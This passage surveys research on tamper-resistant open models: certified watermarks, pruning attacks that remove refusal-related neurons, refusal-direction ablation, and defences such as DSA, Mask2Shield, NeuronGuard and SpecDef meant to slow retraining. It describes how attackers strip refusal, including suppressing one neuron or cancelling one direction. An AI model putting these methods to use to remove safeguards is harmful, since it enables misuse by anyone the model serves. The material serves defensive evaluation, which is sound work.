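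A developer can also use a certificate to control its own updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose that the developer train the model as usual, then move any weight that has left its certified range back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. This could help with medical software, because US regulators allow planned updates to it if the manufacturer shows in advance that they are safe. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that learn by trial and error. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also suggest that publishers of open models could offer certified ranges to people who fine-tune them, but this would not stop an attacker, who would skip the step of moving the weights back.

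### Certified watermarks

Watermarking avoids the problem of the missing noise, because the person who checks the watermark adds the noise. A model's owner can train it to give chosen, usually wrong, answers to a secret set of trigger images. If a suspicious model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) proved how far a thief must move the weights to remove the watermark. The owner needs access to the suspicious model's weights to run the check, which the thief cannot switch off. The owner makes many noisy copies of the model and takes their median accuracy on the trigger images.

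The certificate guarantees that, with noise of 1 per weight, an edit of length 1 cannot push the median trigger accuracy below the original 16th percentile. For a ten-class image classifier, Bansal and colleagues certified a trigger accuracy of at least 51% after any edit of length 1, but only 5% at length 1.2. The watermark lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

Ordinary fine-tuning soon moves the weights outside the certified region. At a low learning rate, it moved them by 2.85 during the first pass through the training data, exceeding a distance of 1 after roughly a third of that pass. At a rate ten times higher, it moved them by about 20. Bansal and colleagues argue that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless, because some edits of that length make the classifier no better than guessing. But fine-tuning can move the weights much further while the model still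 works, and a thief would choose that kind of edit.

The watermark lasted much longer than the certificate guaranteed. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at either rate, trigger accuracy on this classifier was still 100% in the owner's test. A different attack, which trained the model to imitate its own original answers while penalizing large weights, reduced trigger accuracy to zero.

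## What do proofs and tests show about repeated pruning?

Removing a single neuron can move the weights further than distance-based certificates allow, so a guarantee against pruning has to be based on the number of neurons removed. Under such a guarantee, the model would still refuse after an attacker removed any K neurons. Researchers have a formula that would provide this guarantee if neurons' contributions to refusal were additive, but they are not. Researchers have also tested defended models against pruning attacks. Some of these tests use cumulative pruning, in which each round removes more neurons without restoring those removed earlier.

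### How few neurons refusal can depend on

Suppose a model refuses only because 100 of its neurons make it likely to begin its reply with "I'm sorry". An attacker who removes them gets a model that complies. It still writes well because almost all of its neurons are intact. If 50,000 neurons had this effect, the attacker would have to remove many that the model also needs for ordinary language.

Some real models seem close to the first case. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*) report that suppressing one neuron was enough to bypass refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of the neurons. They also found that the key neurons for safety and for helpfulness overlap a lot, which helps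 explain why heavy pruning damages ordinary answers.

Other evidence suggests that safety training has broader effects. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied DPO, a common way of training models on ranked answers. In four models, the neurons linked to toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, and the rest came from changes across all the feed-forward neurons. Toxicity is not the same as refusal, but the two kinds of result are compatible in any case, because training can change many neurons while a few of them remain indispensable.

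Most pruning attacks and defences deal only with the feed-forward layers, but safety may also depend on other layers. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that the neurons that matter for safety make up less than 1% of all parameters and lie mostly in the attention layers.

### Training with the neurons switched off

The developer can look for the neurons that refusal relies on, switch them off by holding them at zero, and train the model to refuse using other neurons. Afterwards the developer switches all the neurons back on and releases the complete model.

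SafeNeuron is an earlier, milder defence. According to Ying and colleagues, it freezes the weights of the important neurons while the rest of the model learns additional safety responses. The frozen neurons still work during training, so training puts less pressure on the model to develop a replacement for them.

Ying and colleagues' own method, Mask2Shield, switches the neurons off for the first 50 tokens of each refusal. The number of neurons switched off ranged from 2,548 to 3,926 in three of their models. On harmless requests, all the neurons stay on and the model learns to reproduce the original model's answers.

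In distributed safety alignment (DSA), Xie and colleagues estimate how much removing each neuron would weaken refusal, and keep the 8,000 neurons with the largest effect switched off throughout training. They also switch off a random 15% of the remaining activations at every step, to keep refusal from depending on another small group of neurons.

The neurons that refusal relies on change as the weights change, so *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repeats its search for them every 200 training steps. When a fixed list was used instead, the success rate of a pruning attack on a defended Llama model rose from 4% to 29%. When the search was repeated only every 800 steps, the rate was 26%.

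Dashtbani and Dmitrienko remove the neurons gradually, starting with the most important, and restore them all at the end. They expected removing them all at once to damage the model and make refusal harder to rebuild. In their test on Gemma-2-2B, the attacked model's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 with immediate removal and 0.23 with gradual removal.

### A bound for K removed neurons

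Xie and colleagues support their method with a short calculation. Let r be the refusal margin for one harmful prompt, meaning how strongly the model favors refusing over complying. The model refuses as long as r is positive. Suppose r is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂, … from the individual neurons, plus a constant that pruning does not affect. Removing a set of K neurons subtracts their contributions from r.

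The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large that loss can be. The square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares. The squares for the removed neurons cannot add up to more than the squares for all the neurons, c₁² + c₂² + …, which we can call Q. The loss is therefore at most √(K·Q), and

remaining margin ≥ r − √(K·Q).

The model keeps refusing whenever K is below r²/Q.

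If r = 4 and 10,000 neurons contribute equally, each contributes 0.0004 and Q is 0.0016. The limit is 16/0.0016, or 10,000, so refusal survives the removal of any 9,999 neurons. With the same r, if 100 neurons contribute equally, each contributes 0.04, Q is 0.16 and the limit is 100. The two models refuse equally firmly before the attack, but the first can lose about a hundred times as many neurons and still refuse.

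When contributions are unequal, the bound can be far too conservative. Suppose one neuron contributes 2 and another 10,000 together contribute 2. Q is just over 4, so the bound guarantees refusal only up to K = 3, but the attacker would have to remove all 10,001 neurons to bring the margin to zero. Anyone who knew the contributions could find the exact limit by subtracting them from the margin, largest first.

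Neurons that reduce r also affect how many removals refusal can withstand. If 6,000 neurons add 0.002 each and 4,000 subtract 0.002 each, r is again 4, but removing 2,000 of the first group brings it to zero. The bound guarantees refusal below K = 400. Refusal is therefore not necessarily robust just because many neurons contribute to it.

The bound is more useful for explaining the random part of DSA's training. Switching off a random share p of the neurons, and scaling up the others to compensate, makes the margin fluctuate with variance Q·p/(1 − p). With p at 15%, the typical fluctuation is 0.17 for the model with 100 equal contributions and 0.017 for the model with 10,000. A drop in the margin raises the training loss more than an equal rise lowers it, so fluctuations increase the average loss. Training therefore favours a smaller Q, which means spreading refusal over more neurons. This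 effect weakens when the model already refuses very confidently, because the usual loss is then almost flat.

### Why the bound does not certify a real model

A neuron's contribution in this calculation is its activity multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to a small change in that activity. This describes small changes well, but removing thousands of neurons can completely change the sensitivities.

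The assumption of fixed contributions fails when neurons can back each other up, which is the situation these defences try to create. Suppose two neurons have activities a and b, both equal to 1, and either neuron alone is enough for a firm refusal, so that r = 4 × min(1, a + b). A small change to either activity has no effect, because their sum stays above 1. Both contributions are therefore zero, Q is zero, and the bound treats the whole margin as a constant that pruning cannot reduce. But removing both neurons brings the margin to zero. The calculation assigns a backup neuron a contribution of zero while the neuron it backs up is still working. *CircuitBreak* (2026), a study of pruning attacks, likewise relies on the observation that some neurons become important only after others are removed.

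Xie and colleagues' version of Q also leaves out the 8,000 neurons that they switch off in training. This is correct during training, but those neurons are active again in the released model, where an attacker can remove them too. In the example with 10,000 equal contributions, suppose 100 restored neurons each add 0.1, which raises the margin from 4 to 14. Leaving them out of Q gives a bound of 122,500 removed neurons, about twelve times the number that contribute, while including them gives a bound of only 195.

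The margin and the contributions are also specific to each prompt. Xie and colleagues report no measured values of r or Q, so the bound cannot be calculated from the paper for any of their models. They describe the analysis as "a local mechanism-level justification rather than a global guarantee".

Gao and colleagues present a theorem as a formal guarantee for NeuronGuard, but it has similar problems. Let s be the number of safety neurons in a layer, α the chance that an attacker can exploit a given one, and ρ the share of them that the defender switches off. The attacker's chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^s without the defence and 1 − (1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s) with it. For s = 100, α = 5% and ρ = 80%, these chances are 99.4% and 64%. The theorem uses these formulas to show that an upper limit on the attack success rate is no higher with the defence than without it.

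Lowering an upper limit on the attacker's success rate does not necessarily lower the rate. The proof also assumes that the switched-off neurons stay at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues release the model with them active. In the theorem, the attacker needs to exploit only one neuron, so more safety neurons mean more chances to succeed. By that logic, spreading refusal over more neurons would make a model less safe, contrary to the idea behind the defence.

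The theorem also requires the model to give nearly the same output with the neurons on as with them off. The permitted difference, measured as a KL divergence, is 0.06 in the example above. With 1,000 safety neurons instead of 100, it falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is probably too small to achieve in practice.

For K = 1, a laboratory could test every possible removal instead of relying on a formula. Removing each neuron of Llama-3.2-1B in turn and asking the 313 StrongREJECT prompts each time would take about 41 million replies, which a well-equipped laboratory could generate. If the model chose its words without randomness, the result would be a certificate for those prompts and the judge the laboratory used. Kazemi and colleagues' finding suggests that some models would fail even this check. It would already be impractical for K = 2.

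### What happened when researchers pruned defended models

In the main DSA test, the attacker ranked the defended model's neurons in two ways and removed about 3,700 of them, or 0.7% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. This attack made the original model answer 279 of the 313 harmful prompts. It succeeded on 183 prompts against SafeNeuron and on 9 against DSA.

The DSA model still worked after this attack, so damage to the model does not explain the low number of successes. The model's score on a set of school science questions fell only from 62.6% to 61.3%, its score on arithmetic problems rose from 80.7% to 81.8%, and it answered every harmless request in a separate test.

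Ying and colleagues ran a similar attack on ten models. It succeeded on 80 to 279 prompts per model before Mask2Shield training and on 1 to 44 afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the count fell from 279 to 35. The two studies ran the attack differently, so these results don't show that DSA is the better defence. On the undefended Llama-3.2-1B, Xie and colleagues counted 210 successes and Ying and colleagues counted 265.

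All these defences also give the model more refusal training, which could help even if every neuron stayed on. Each study tested this by training a version without switching the selected neurons off:

| Study and model | No defence | Refusal training only | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 of 313 | 220 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 71% | 4% |
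| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, Gemma-2-2B | score 0.71 | score 0.52 | score 0.23 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 279 of 313 | 21 to 38 of 313 | 9 of 313 |

(Xie and colleagues give one range for refusal training alone and for versions with only one of their two ways of switching neurons off.)

Choosing the right neurons mattered in two of the studies. When Ying and colleagues switched off the same number of neurons at random, the attack still succeeded on 209 prompts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko got a score of 0.50 when they removed neurons at random, hardly better than with refusal training alone.

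Gao and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because switching neurons off helped only when they also trained the model to give similar outputs with and without those neurons. Otherwise, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, slightly more often than after refusal training alone.

In the DSA study, the full method reduced the number of successes from 279 to 9, and refusal training alone accounted for at least 241 of the 270 removed. Switching neurons off still helped, but it accounted for at most 29. Xie and colleagues used more than three times as many harmful prompts as Ying and colleagues and a learning rate 20 times higher, which may explain why their refusal training had so much more effect.

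### Repeated rounds and the figure of 8,004 neurons

Xie and colleagues also pruned the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B in further rounds, ranking the neurons again each time. The second round brought the total to 7,401 pruned neurons and quadrupled the number of prompts on which the attack succeeded, to 38. The third brought the total to 10,191 neurons and raised the number of successes only to 39.

In a separate experiment, they kept finding and removing the neurons that refusal relied on most until refusal had weakened to a set threshold. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the DSA model, about 44 times as many. Both figures are upper limits on the minimum number needed, because removing a better-chosen set of neurons might weaken refusal as much with fewer.

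The threshold of 8,004 neurons is also not an estimate of the breaking budget, the number of removals at which the model becomes useful to an attacker. In the other experiment, the model gave harmful answers to only about one prompt in eight even after losing 10,191 neurons.

The number of neurons the attacker had to remove before refusal failed is also suspiciously close to 8,000, the number switched off in training. The attack may have found many of the same neurons, so that refusal held until the attacker had removed about as many as the model had learned to do without. If so, the result reflects the training conditions more than a general spread of refusal. Repeating the experiment on models trained with 3,000 or 15,000 neurons off would help test this explanation. Xie and colleagues trained such models but report this measurement only for 8,000.

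### When pruning destroys the model

Ying and colleagues' cumulative test on Llama-3.2-1B shows that a success count can be hard to interpret. They ranked the defended model's neurons once, then removed larger and larger shares from the top of the list.

| Neurons removed | Judged harmful, top-ranked neurons removed | Judged harmful, random neurons removed | Valid answers, top-ranked neurons removed |
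|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (655) | 1 of 313 | 1 of 313 | 313 of 313 |
| 1% (1,311) | 2 | 1 | 313 |
| 2% (2,621) | 11 | 2 | 313 |
| 5% (6,554) | 18 | 2 | 213 (68%) |
| 10% (13,107) | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The model wrote only nonsense at 10%, so all 16 "successes" recorded there are errors by the harmfulness classifier, which flagged about 5% of the nonsense as harmful.

This also casts doubt on the result at 5%. If the classifier made mistakes at the same rate on the 100 invalid answers at that level, about 5 of the 18 successes would be errors and 13 would be real. But Ying and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 were valid text, so the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 18. The result at 2% is easier to trust because every answer was valid. The number judged harmful rose from 1 at 0.5% to 11 at 2%, so targeted pruning did restore some harmful answers before the model broke down.

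Ying and colleagues conclude that pruning damages coherent writing before it restores much harmful compliance. Their figures support this for one ranking of the neurons in one small model. But they did not rerank the remaining neurons after each removal, so they could have missed backup neurons that became important during pruning. They also did not run the same test on the undefended model, so it is unclear whether the defended model breaks down earlier, later or at the same point.

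Collapse can also make a defence look better than it is, because a broken model gives few harmful answers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko extended an attack called TwinBreak from 5 rounds to 15, removing 15% of the neurons in total. Scores for their four defended models ended between 0.25 and 0.39, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the undefended models after 5 rounds. In three of the four defended models, scores rose more slowly or stopped rising after round 10.

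They take the levelling off of scores as evidence that refusal no longer depends on a few neurons. But they do not report whether the models could still write useful text with 15% of their neurons removed, and Ying and colleagues' model produced no valid text at 10%. TwinBreak tries to spare the neurons needed for ordinary tasks, so its models may have kept working after more pruning. The scores would also level off if the models collapsed in later rounds, because each prompt keeps its highest score from any round.

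A model can also withstand an attack by refusing too many requests. When Xie and colleagues switched off only 1,000 neurons in training, their main attack succeeded on none of the 313 prompts, but the model answered only 32.5% of harmless requests. An attack with a different ranking still succeeded on 168 prompts. They chose 8,000 neurons because that number gave the best balance across these tests, so they partly tuned the method on the attacks used to evaluate it.

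Ying and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left out the training on harmless requests. The attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B then failed on every prompt, but 73 of the model's replies to 100 mathematics problems contained a refusal phrase, compared with none under the full method.

Another of their results may depend on the judge. They trained a separate version of Gemma-2-9B and scored its answers to the StrongREJECT prompts with that benchmark's own grader. Before any pruning, the undefended model scored 0.006 and the defended one 0.26. The defended model's score stayed close to 0.26 after pruning, yet a different judge found at most 2% of its answers harmful on three other sets of prompts. The defence may have made this model more willing to answer some StrongREJECT prompts, or the grader may have misread its replies, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

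### An edit that leaves every neuron in place

Small edits other than pruning can also remove refusal. Researchers cited by Ying and colleagues controlled refusal through a single direction in a model's internal activations. The activations at any point in the model form a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. An edit that cancels one such pattern has rank one, meaning the whole change to a weight matrix can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The edit removes no neurons but can change what all of them contribute.

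Xie and colleagues tested this edit on Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded on 299 of 313 prompts against the original model and on 289 against the DSA model. Their main attack, which removed 3,700 neurons, had succeeded on only 9 prompts against the DSA model. A defence that works well against one kind of edit can therefore be almost useless against another.

The additive model explains how this can happen, because refusal can be spread over many neurons without being spread over many directions. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.0004 to refusal, all by pushing the activations in the same direction. An attacker would have to remove all 10,000 neurons, but could cancel the direction with one edit.

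DSA did better on Llama-3.2-3B, where successful attacks fell from 133 to 17. Xie and colleagues call the method "competitive" against this attack, but that fits only the Llama result. They do not explain why the results differ between the two models.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method lowered the harmfulness score under the same type of attack in all four of their models, although they had not trained against this attack. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.08 for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.75 to 0.05 for Llama-3-8B, from 0.70 to 0.09 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.57 to 0.30 for Llama-3.2-3B. The scores may have fallen because they retrained almost the whole model, whereas Xie and colleagues retrained only the feed-forward networks. But the studies also used different training data and mostly different models, so comparing them doesn't show which difference was responsible.

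Deep Refusal, a defence that trains against the removal of a refusal direction, scored 0.07 on Llama-3-8B in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's tests. It also refused 48% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, while their own method refused 1%.

### How far each attacker adapted

All four studies let the attacker examine the defended model afresh, but they differ in what else the attacker could change.

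| Study | How the attacker adapted | Most pruning tested | Check that the pruned model still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Ranked the neurons afresh, in several ways | 10,191 neurons (about 1.9%) over three rounds | Yes, but only after the first round |
| Ying and colleagues | Ranked the neurons afresh but kept the original attack settings | 10% from a single ranking | Validity of the text, in the cumulative test |
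| Gao and colleagues | Used the defenders' own search for five rounds, and separately a more flexible search | Five rounds | No separate result for the pruned model |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko | Ran the same attack for three times as many rounds | 15% over fifteen rounds | None reported |

Gao and colleagues designed their attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The repeated search succeeded on 9% of prompts against NeuronGuard, compared with 42% against SafeNeuron. The more flexible search looked for neurons that matter in combination, which the defenders' simpler method might miss. It succeeded on 5% of prompts against NeuronGuard and 33% against SafeNeuron.

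However, these attacks may not be especially strong. They succeeded 83% and 75% of the time against the undefended model, compared with 89% for the standard NeuroStrike attack. Their low success rates against NeuronGuard are therefore weaker evidence of its robustness than one would expect from adaptive attacks.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's adaptive attacker runs more rounds but chooses neurons the same way. Changing how the attacker chooses neurons can matter more than adding rounds. They used TwinBreak's ranking to select the neurons for their defence, and the defended Qwen-3-4B scored only 0.13 after five rounds of TwinBreak. The same defended model scored 0.44 under NeuroStrike, which selects neurons differently.

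Ying and colleagues tested the opposite transfer by selecting neurons with NeuroStrike's method and then attacking with TwinBreak. After five rounds, TwinBreak succeeded on 0% to 6% of the prompts in one standard collection, compared with an average of about 96% for undefended models. Protection can therefore carry over to a different ranking, but how well varies with the model and the attack.

None of the four studies reports an attack that combines pruning with removing a refusal direction, or with a prompt written to get around refusals. They tested some of these methods separately. An attacker could use them together, and a defence that withstands each alone might fail against the combination.

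The studies also don't cover attackers who retrain the model, so even a proven minimum number of neurons would limit only attackers who prune.

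## Can a model be made provably slow to retrain?

Attackers can retrain a model instead of pruning it. No defence in the weights can rule out success under unlimited retraining, so researchers have tried to guarantee that retraining takes many updates. One way is to change the model before release so that it gives the same answers but responds badly to further training.

### One attack or the fastest attack

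Let T(A) be the recovery time of an attack A, which is infinite if the attack never reaches its threshold. A robust certificate that promises at least B updates needs

B ≤ T(A) for every attack A in the family.

Suppose three attacks take 400, 90 and 23 updates to retrain a model. A certificate covering only the first could guarantee a minimum of 400 updates, but if it covers all three, the guaranteed minimum can't exceed 23. Including a faster attack would lower that limit further.

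Measuring T requires checks during training. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) introduces a testing framework that tracks the model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, whereas earlier evaluations compared only the start and the end. A run that stops after 500 updates without recovery shows only that T is above 500 for that attack.

### How curvature limits the learning rate

Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the slope of the error. The curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move, limits how large the learning rate can be.

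If a model has one weight w and an error of (h/2)·w², where h is the curvature, the slope of the error is h·w, and an update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)·w. Suppose an attacker starts at w = 1 and wants to reach 0. If h = 2 and η = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.8, and w falls below 0.1 after 11 updates. If h = 200, the same learning rate multiplies w by −19, so w goes from 1 to −19 to 361. Training works only if η is below 2/h, which is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove the same limit for models with many weights, with the largest curvature in any direction in place of h, assuming that the curvature is positive in every direction.

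High curvature alone does not slow this attacker down. With curvature h = 200 and learning rate η = 0.001, each update still multiplies w by 0.8, so recovery still takes 11 updates. At η = 1/h, recovery takes one update for any h.

Training becomes slow when a steep direction requires a learning rate that is too small for a flat one. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the attacker has to reduce an error of 1 in both to below 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the steep direction takes one update and the flat one takes 22. If the steep curvature is 1,000, the learning rate has to be below 0.002, and even at a rate just under that limit, the flat direction needs about 1,150 updates. This change raises the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, from 10 to 1,000. But an attacker who used a separate learning rate for each direction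 could finish both in one update, so the result holds only for plain gradient descent.

Training can also fail because the learning rate has a practical minimum. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶. One reason is rounding, since adding a millionth to a weight of 0.02 changes nothing in a common 16-bit number format. If the largest curvature is above 2 million, the highest stable learning rate falls below that minimum, so no rate works. However, the minimum is a measured value that depends on the model, the format and the training method.

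Developers of language models normally want training to be fast. *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes a way to keep curvature within a budget by gradually adding depth to a model during training without changing its outputs. The method widened the range of stable learning rates and reduced sudden jumps in the error.

### The same outputs, a different training speed

A function-preserving rescaling changes a model's weights without changing its outputs, but it can alter training. For instance, a model with weights a and b that outputs a·b·x will output x both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 100 and b = 0.01, so a user who only sends inputs can't tell the two versions apart.

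Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 2x, where x is 1 or −1, so ab must equal 2. The error is ½(ab − 2)², and its slope with respect to b is (ab − 2)·a, which is −1 in the first model and −100 in the second. The largest curvature is 1 in the first model and 10,000 in the second. The table gives the value of ab after a single update.

| Learning rate | Starting from a = 1, b = 1 | Starting from a = 100, b = 0.01 |
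|---|---|---|
| 0.414 | 2.00 | about 4,140 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0002 | 2.00 |

Rescaling makes the attack fail at the higher learning rate, but at the lower rate it reduces the number of updates the attack needs from thousands to one. The original and rescaled models each have a learning rate at which one update is enough, so a certificate that covers every learning rate cannot guarantee more than one update for either model.

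A minimum learning rate can make training unstable. With a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001, the highest stable rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the attacker cannot go below 10⁻⁶, the first update takes ab from 1 to about 101, far past the target. The attacker could still inspect a and b, set both back to 1, and train normally.

Large models allow the same kind of rescaling. Attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every product unchanged. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent on rescaled weights is equivalent to gradient descent on the original weights with different step sizes. Multiplying one group of weights by 100 and dividing the other by 100 makes the equivalent steps 10,000 times smaller for the first group and 10,000 times larger for the second.

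Rescaling a language model's queries and keys can either slow retraining or speed it up. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, rescaling by a factor of 24 raised the median time to 60% accuracy on the attacker's training data from 125 updates to 225. In a much smaller model from which an ability had been removed, rescaling by a factor of 32 cut recovery from 280 updates to 25, although this was a single comparison. An attacker can easily try such rescalings before training, so a robust certificate has to hold for the fastest-training version the attacker can reach. This requirement also limits any certificate based on the information removed from a model.

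### A lower bound on curvature

For a language model, the curvatures form a table called the Hessian, with one row and one column for every weight. The steepest curvature is given by the table's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the table can stretch a list of numbers. Computing the table is infeasible for a model with billions of weights, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on its largest singular value that depends on the weights of a single layer.

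Some blocks of the Hessian are products of three matrices, A·B·C, where B is one layer's weight matrix and A and C depend on the rest of the network. In a network with three layers, the block that links the first and third layers has the second layer's weights in the middle. The whole table must stretch at least as much as any block of it. With σ for a singular value, this gives

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂.

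Here σ(B) is the largest singular value of B, and the bound can use whichever singular values of A and C make it highest. Each cosine measures how closely a direction that one matrix stretches lines up with a direction that the next one stretches. If the two directions are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the bound is uninformative.

Suppose, using invented values, that σ(A) = 2, σ(B) = 3, σ(C) = 0.5, and the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. The bound is 0.6. Multiplying σ(B) by a million raises it to 600,000 if the other factors stay the same, so the highest stable learning rate is at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. That is still above the practical minimum of 10⁻⁶, so the defender would need a larger multiplier, such as ten million.

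SpecDef (spectral deformation) is the defence that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues based on this bound. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor α and inserts an extra layer next to each to cancel the change in the output. The inserted layer receives inputs up to α times larger than before, so a small change to its weights has a much larger effect on the output. The weight b behaves the same way in the two-weight model when a is large.

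The method needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. With α at a billion, scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point.

### Recovery at different learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences. The attacker retrained each model to answer WMDP-bio, a test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers counted the updates until accuracy passed 60% or the model collapsed, meaning that its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) doubled. The table shows average counts over three runs for some of the defences.

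| Model | Accuracy before attack | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 41% | not given | not given | over 510 | 126 |
| SpecDef on ELM, α = 10,000 | 20% | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

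(Deep Ignorance is a separate model whose developers filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. An unfiltered version learned nothing at rates below 10⁻⁵. The other defences are changes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.)

RMU, RepNoise and TAR appeared to withstand the attack at the lowest learning rate, but each failed within 66 updates at the highest. An evaluator who tested only the lowest rate would have overstated RMU's resistance by a factor of at least 22. The smallest number in each row is only an upper limit on the recovery time that a robust certificate could guarantee.

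All of SpecDef's runs collapsed after 10 updates, with accuracy on the biology test still below 20%. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count collapse as a success for the defence, which is fair for a single run. But an attacker who has a copy of the original weights can start again with other settings, so the result is little guide to how long a persistent attacker would need.

A multiplier (α) of 10,000 did not stop every attack. Some runs collapsed when the attacker trained a SpecDef model on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. But at four of the five learning rates tested, at least one of the three runs passed 60% harmfulness within 20 updates without collapsing. The same model without SpecDef needed between 63 and 293 updates at those rates, so the defence made some attacks much faster. With α at a million, every run collapsed.

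Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expected this because SpecDef also makes the slopes steeper, which speeds up training as long as the steps remain stable. They intend the method only for multipliers large enough to cause collapse. They saw the same pattern with gpt-oss-20b at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The unmodified model took 580 updates to reach the attacker's goal. With α at 1,000, the runs ended after 16 updates on average, some by succeeding and some by collapsing. With α at 10,000, they all collapsed.

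They also tried training methods designed to cope with uneven curvature. The most successful, Muon, brought the unmodified model past 60% on the biology test in 316 updates at one learning rate. With α at 1,000, it needed only 140 updates on average. With α at 100,000, every Muon run collapsed.

The theorem does not give the multiplier at which every run will collapse, so the developer has to find it by testing. The paper proposes choosing the layers and the multiplier through trial runs "as part of a 'certification' process". That process would demonstrate robustness empirically but would not prove it.

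### Do the iteration counts bind every attacker?

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also quote two formulas for the number of updates that training takes. Let L be an upper limit on the curvature, d the distance from the released weights to the attacker's target, and ε the remaining error the attacker will accept. For Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent, the formula is

k ≥ √(2·L·d²/ε) − 1.

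The inequality gives a sufficient number of updates, not the minimum an attacker needs. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the attacker runs at least this many updates, the error is certain to be below ε, though it may get there sooner.

The one-weight model can be retrained in far fewer updates than the formulas give. With h = 100 and a start at w = 1, L is 100 and d is 1. For ε = 0.01, the first formula gives 141 updates, but plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 needs one. The second formula, (L·d/ε)², applies to any smooth loss and counts updates until the slope is below ε. It gives 100 million updates for the same problem.

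A larger L raises both counts, but this only weakens the attacker's guarantee of success and does not establish that the attack will be slow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work on condition numbers, which relied on this type of formula.

Optimization theory does have proven lower bounds. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a faster rate than Nesterov's method across all convex functions with curvature up to L. The proof constructs a function that is hard for every such method. To certify a released model, a developer would have to show that the attacker's loss function is that hard, and high curvature is not enough to show this.

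A calculation shows what a real lower bound needs. Suppose the attacker uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of at most 0.0001, the gradient's norm never exceeds 5, and every setting of the weights that makes the attack succeed lies at least 0.05 from the released weights. Each update then moves the weights by at most 0.0005, so the attack takes at least 100 updates. For a language model, all three assumptions are hard to justify. The attacker chooses the learning rate, and the stability limit doesn't rule out a larger one. The gradient limit has to hold everywhere the attack might go, but the developer can measure the gradient only at particular points. The developer also has to prove a minimum distance over all harmful settings, and measuring the distance to one known setting doesn't do that.

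Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They write that a certificate of resistance has to bound the progress an attacker can make along every permitted path, and that a measurement of the released model cannot provide that bound if training changes the features the model uses.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues come closer by proving a lower bound on the error that remains after a given number of gradient descent updates. The bound is a term that shrinks slowly when the condition number is high, minus a term that grows with the squares of the slopes encountered during training. A high condition number is therefore guaranteed to slow the attack only if the slopes stay small, so the researchers want a defended model to be on a plateau, where harmful training data produces hardly any slope. On a plateau alone, an attacker could compensate with a higher learning rate, which a steep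 direction elsewhere is meant to prevent.

This bound does not give a certificate for a language model either. Its second term depends on slopes at points the attack reaches only after the model is released, so the developer cannot calculate the bound in advance. The proof also requires positive curvature in every direction, which is impossible for a model that allows continuous rescaling. In the two-weight example, every pair with ab = 2 gives zero error, so the attacker can move along that curve without changing the error, and the curvature in that direction is zero.

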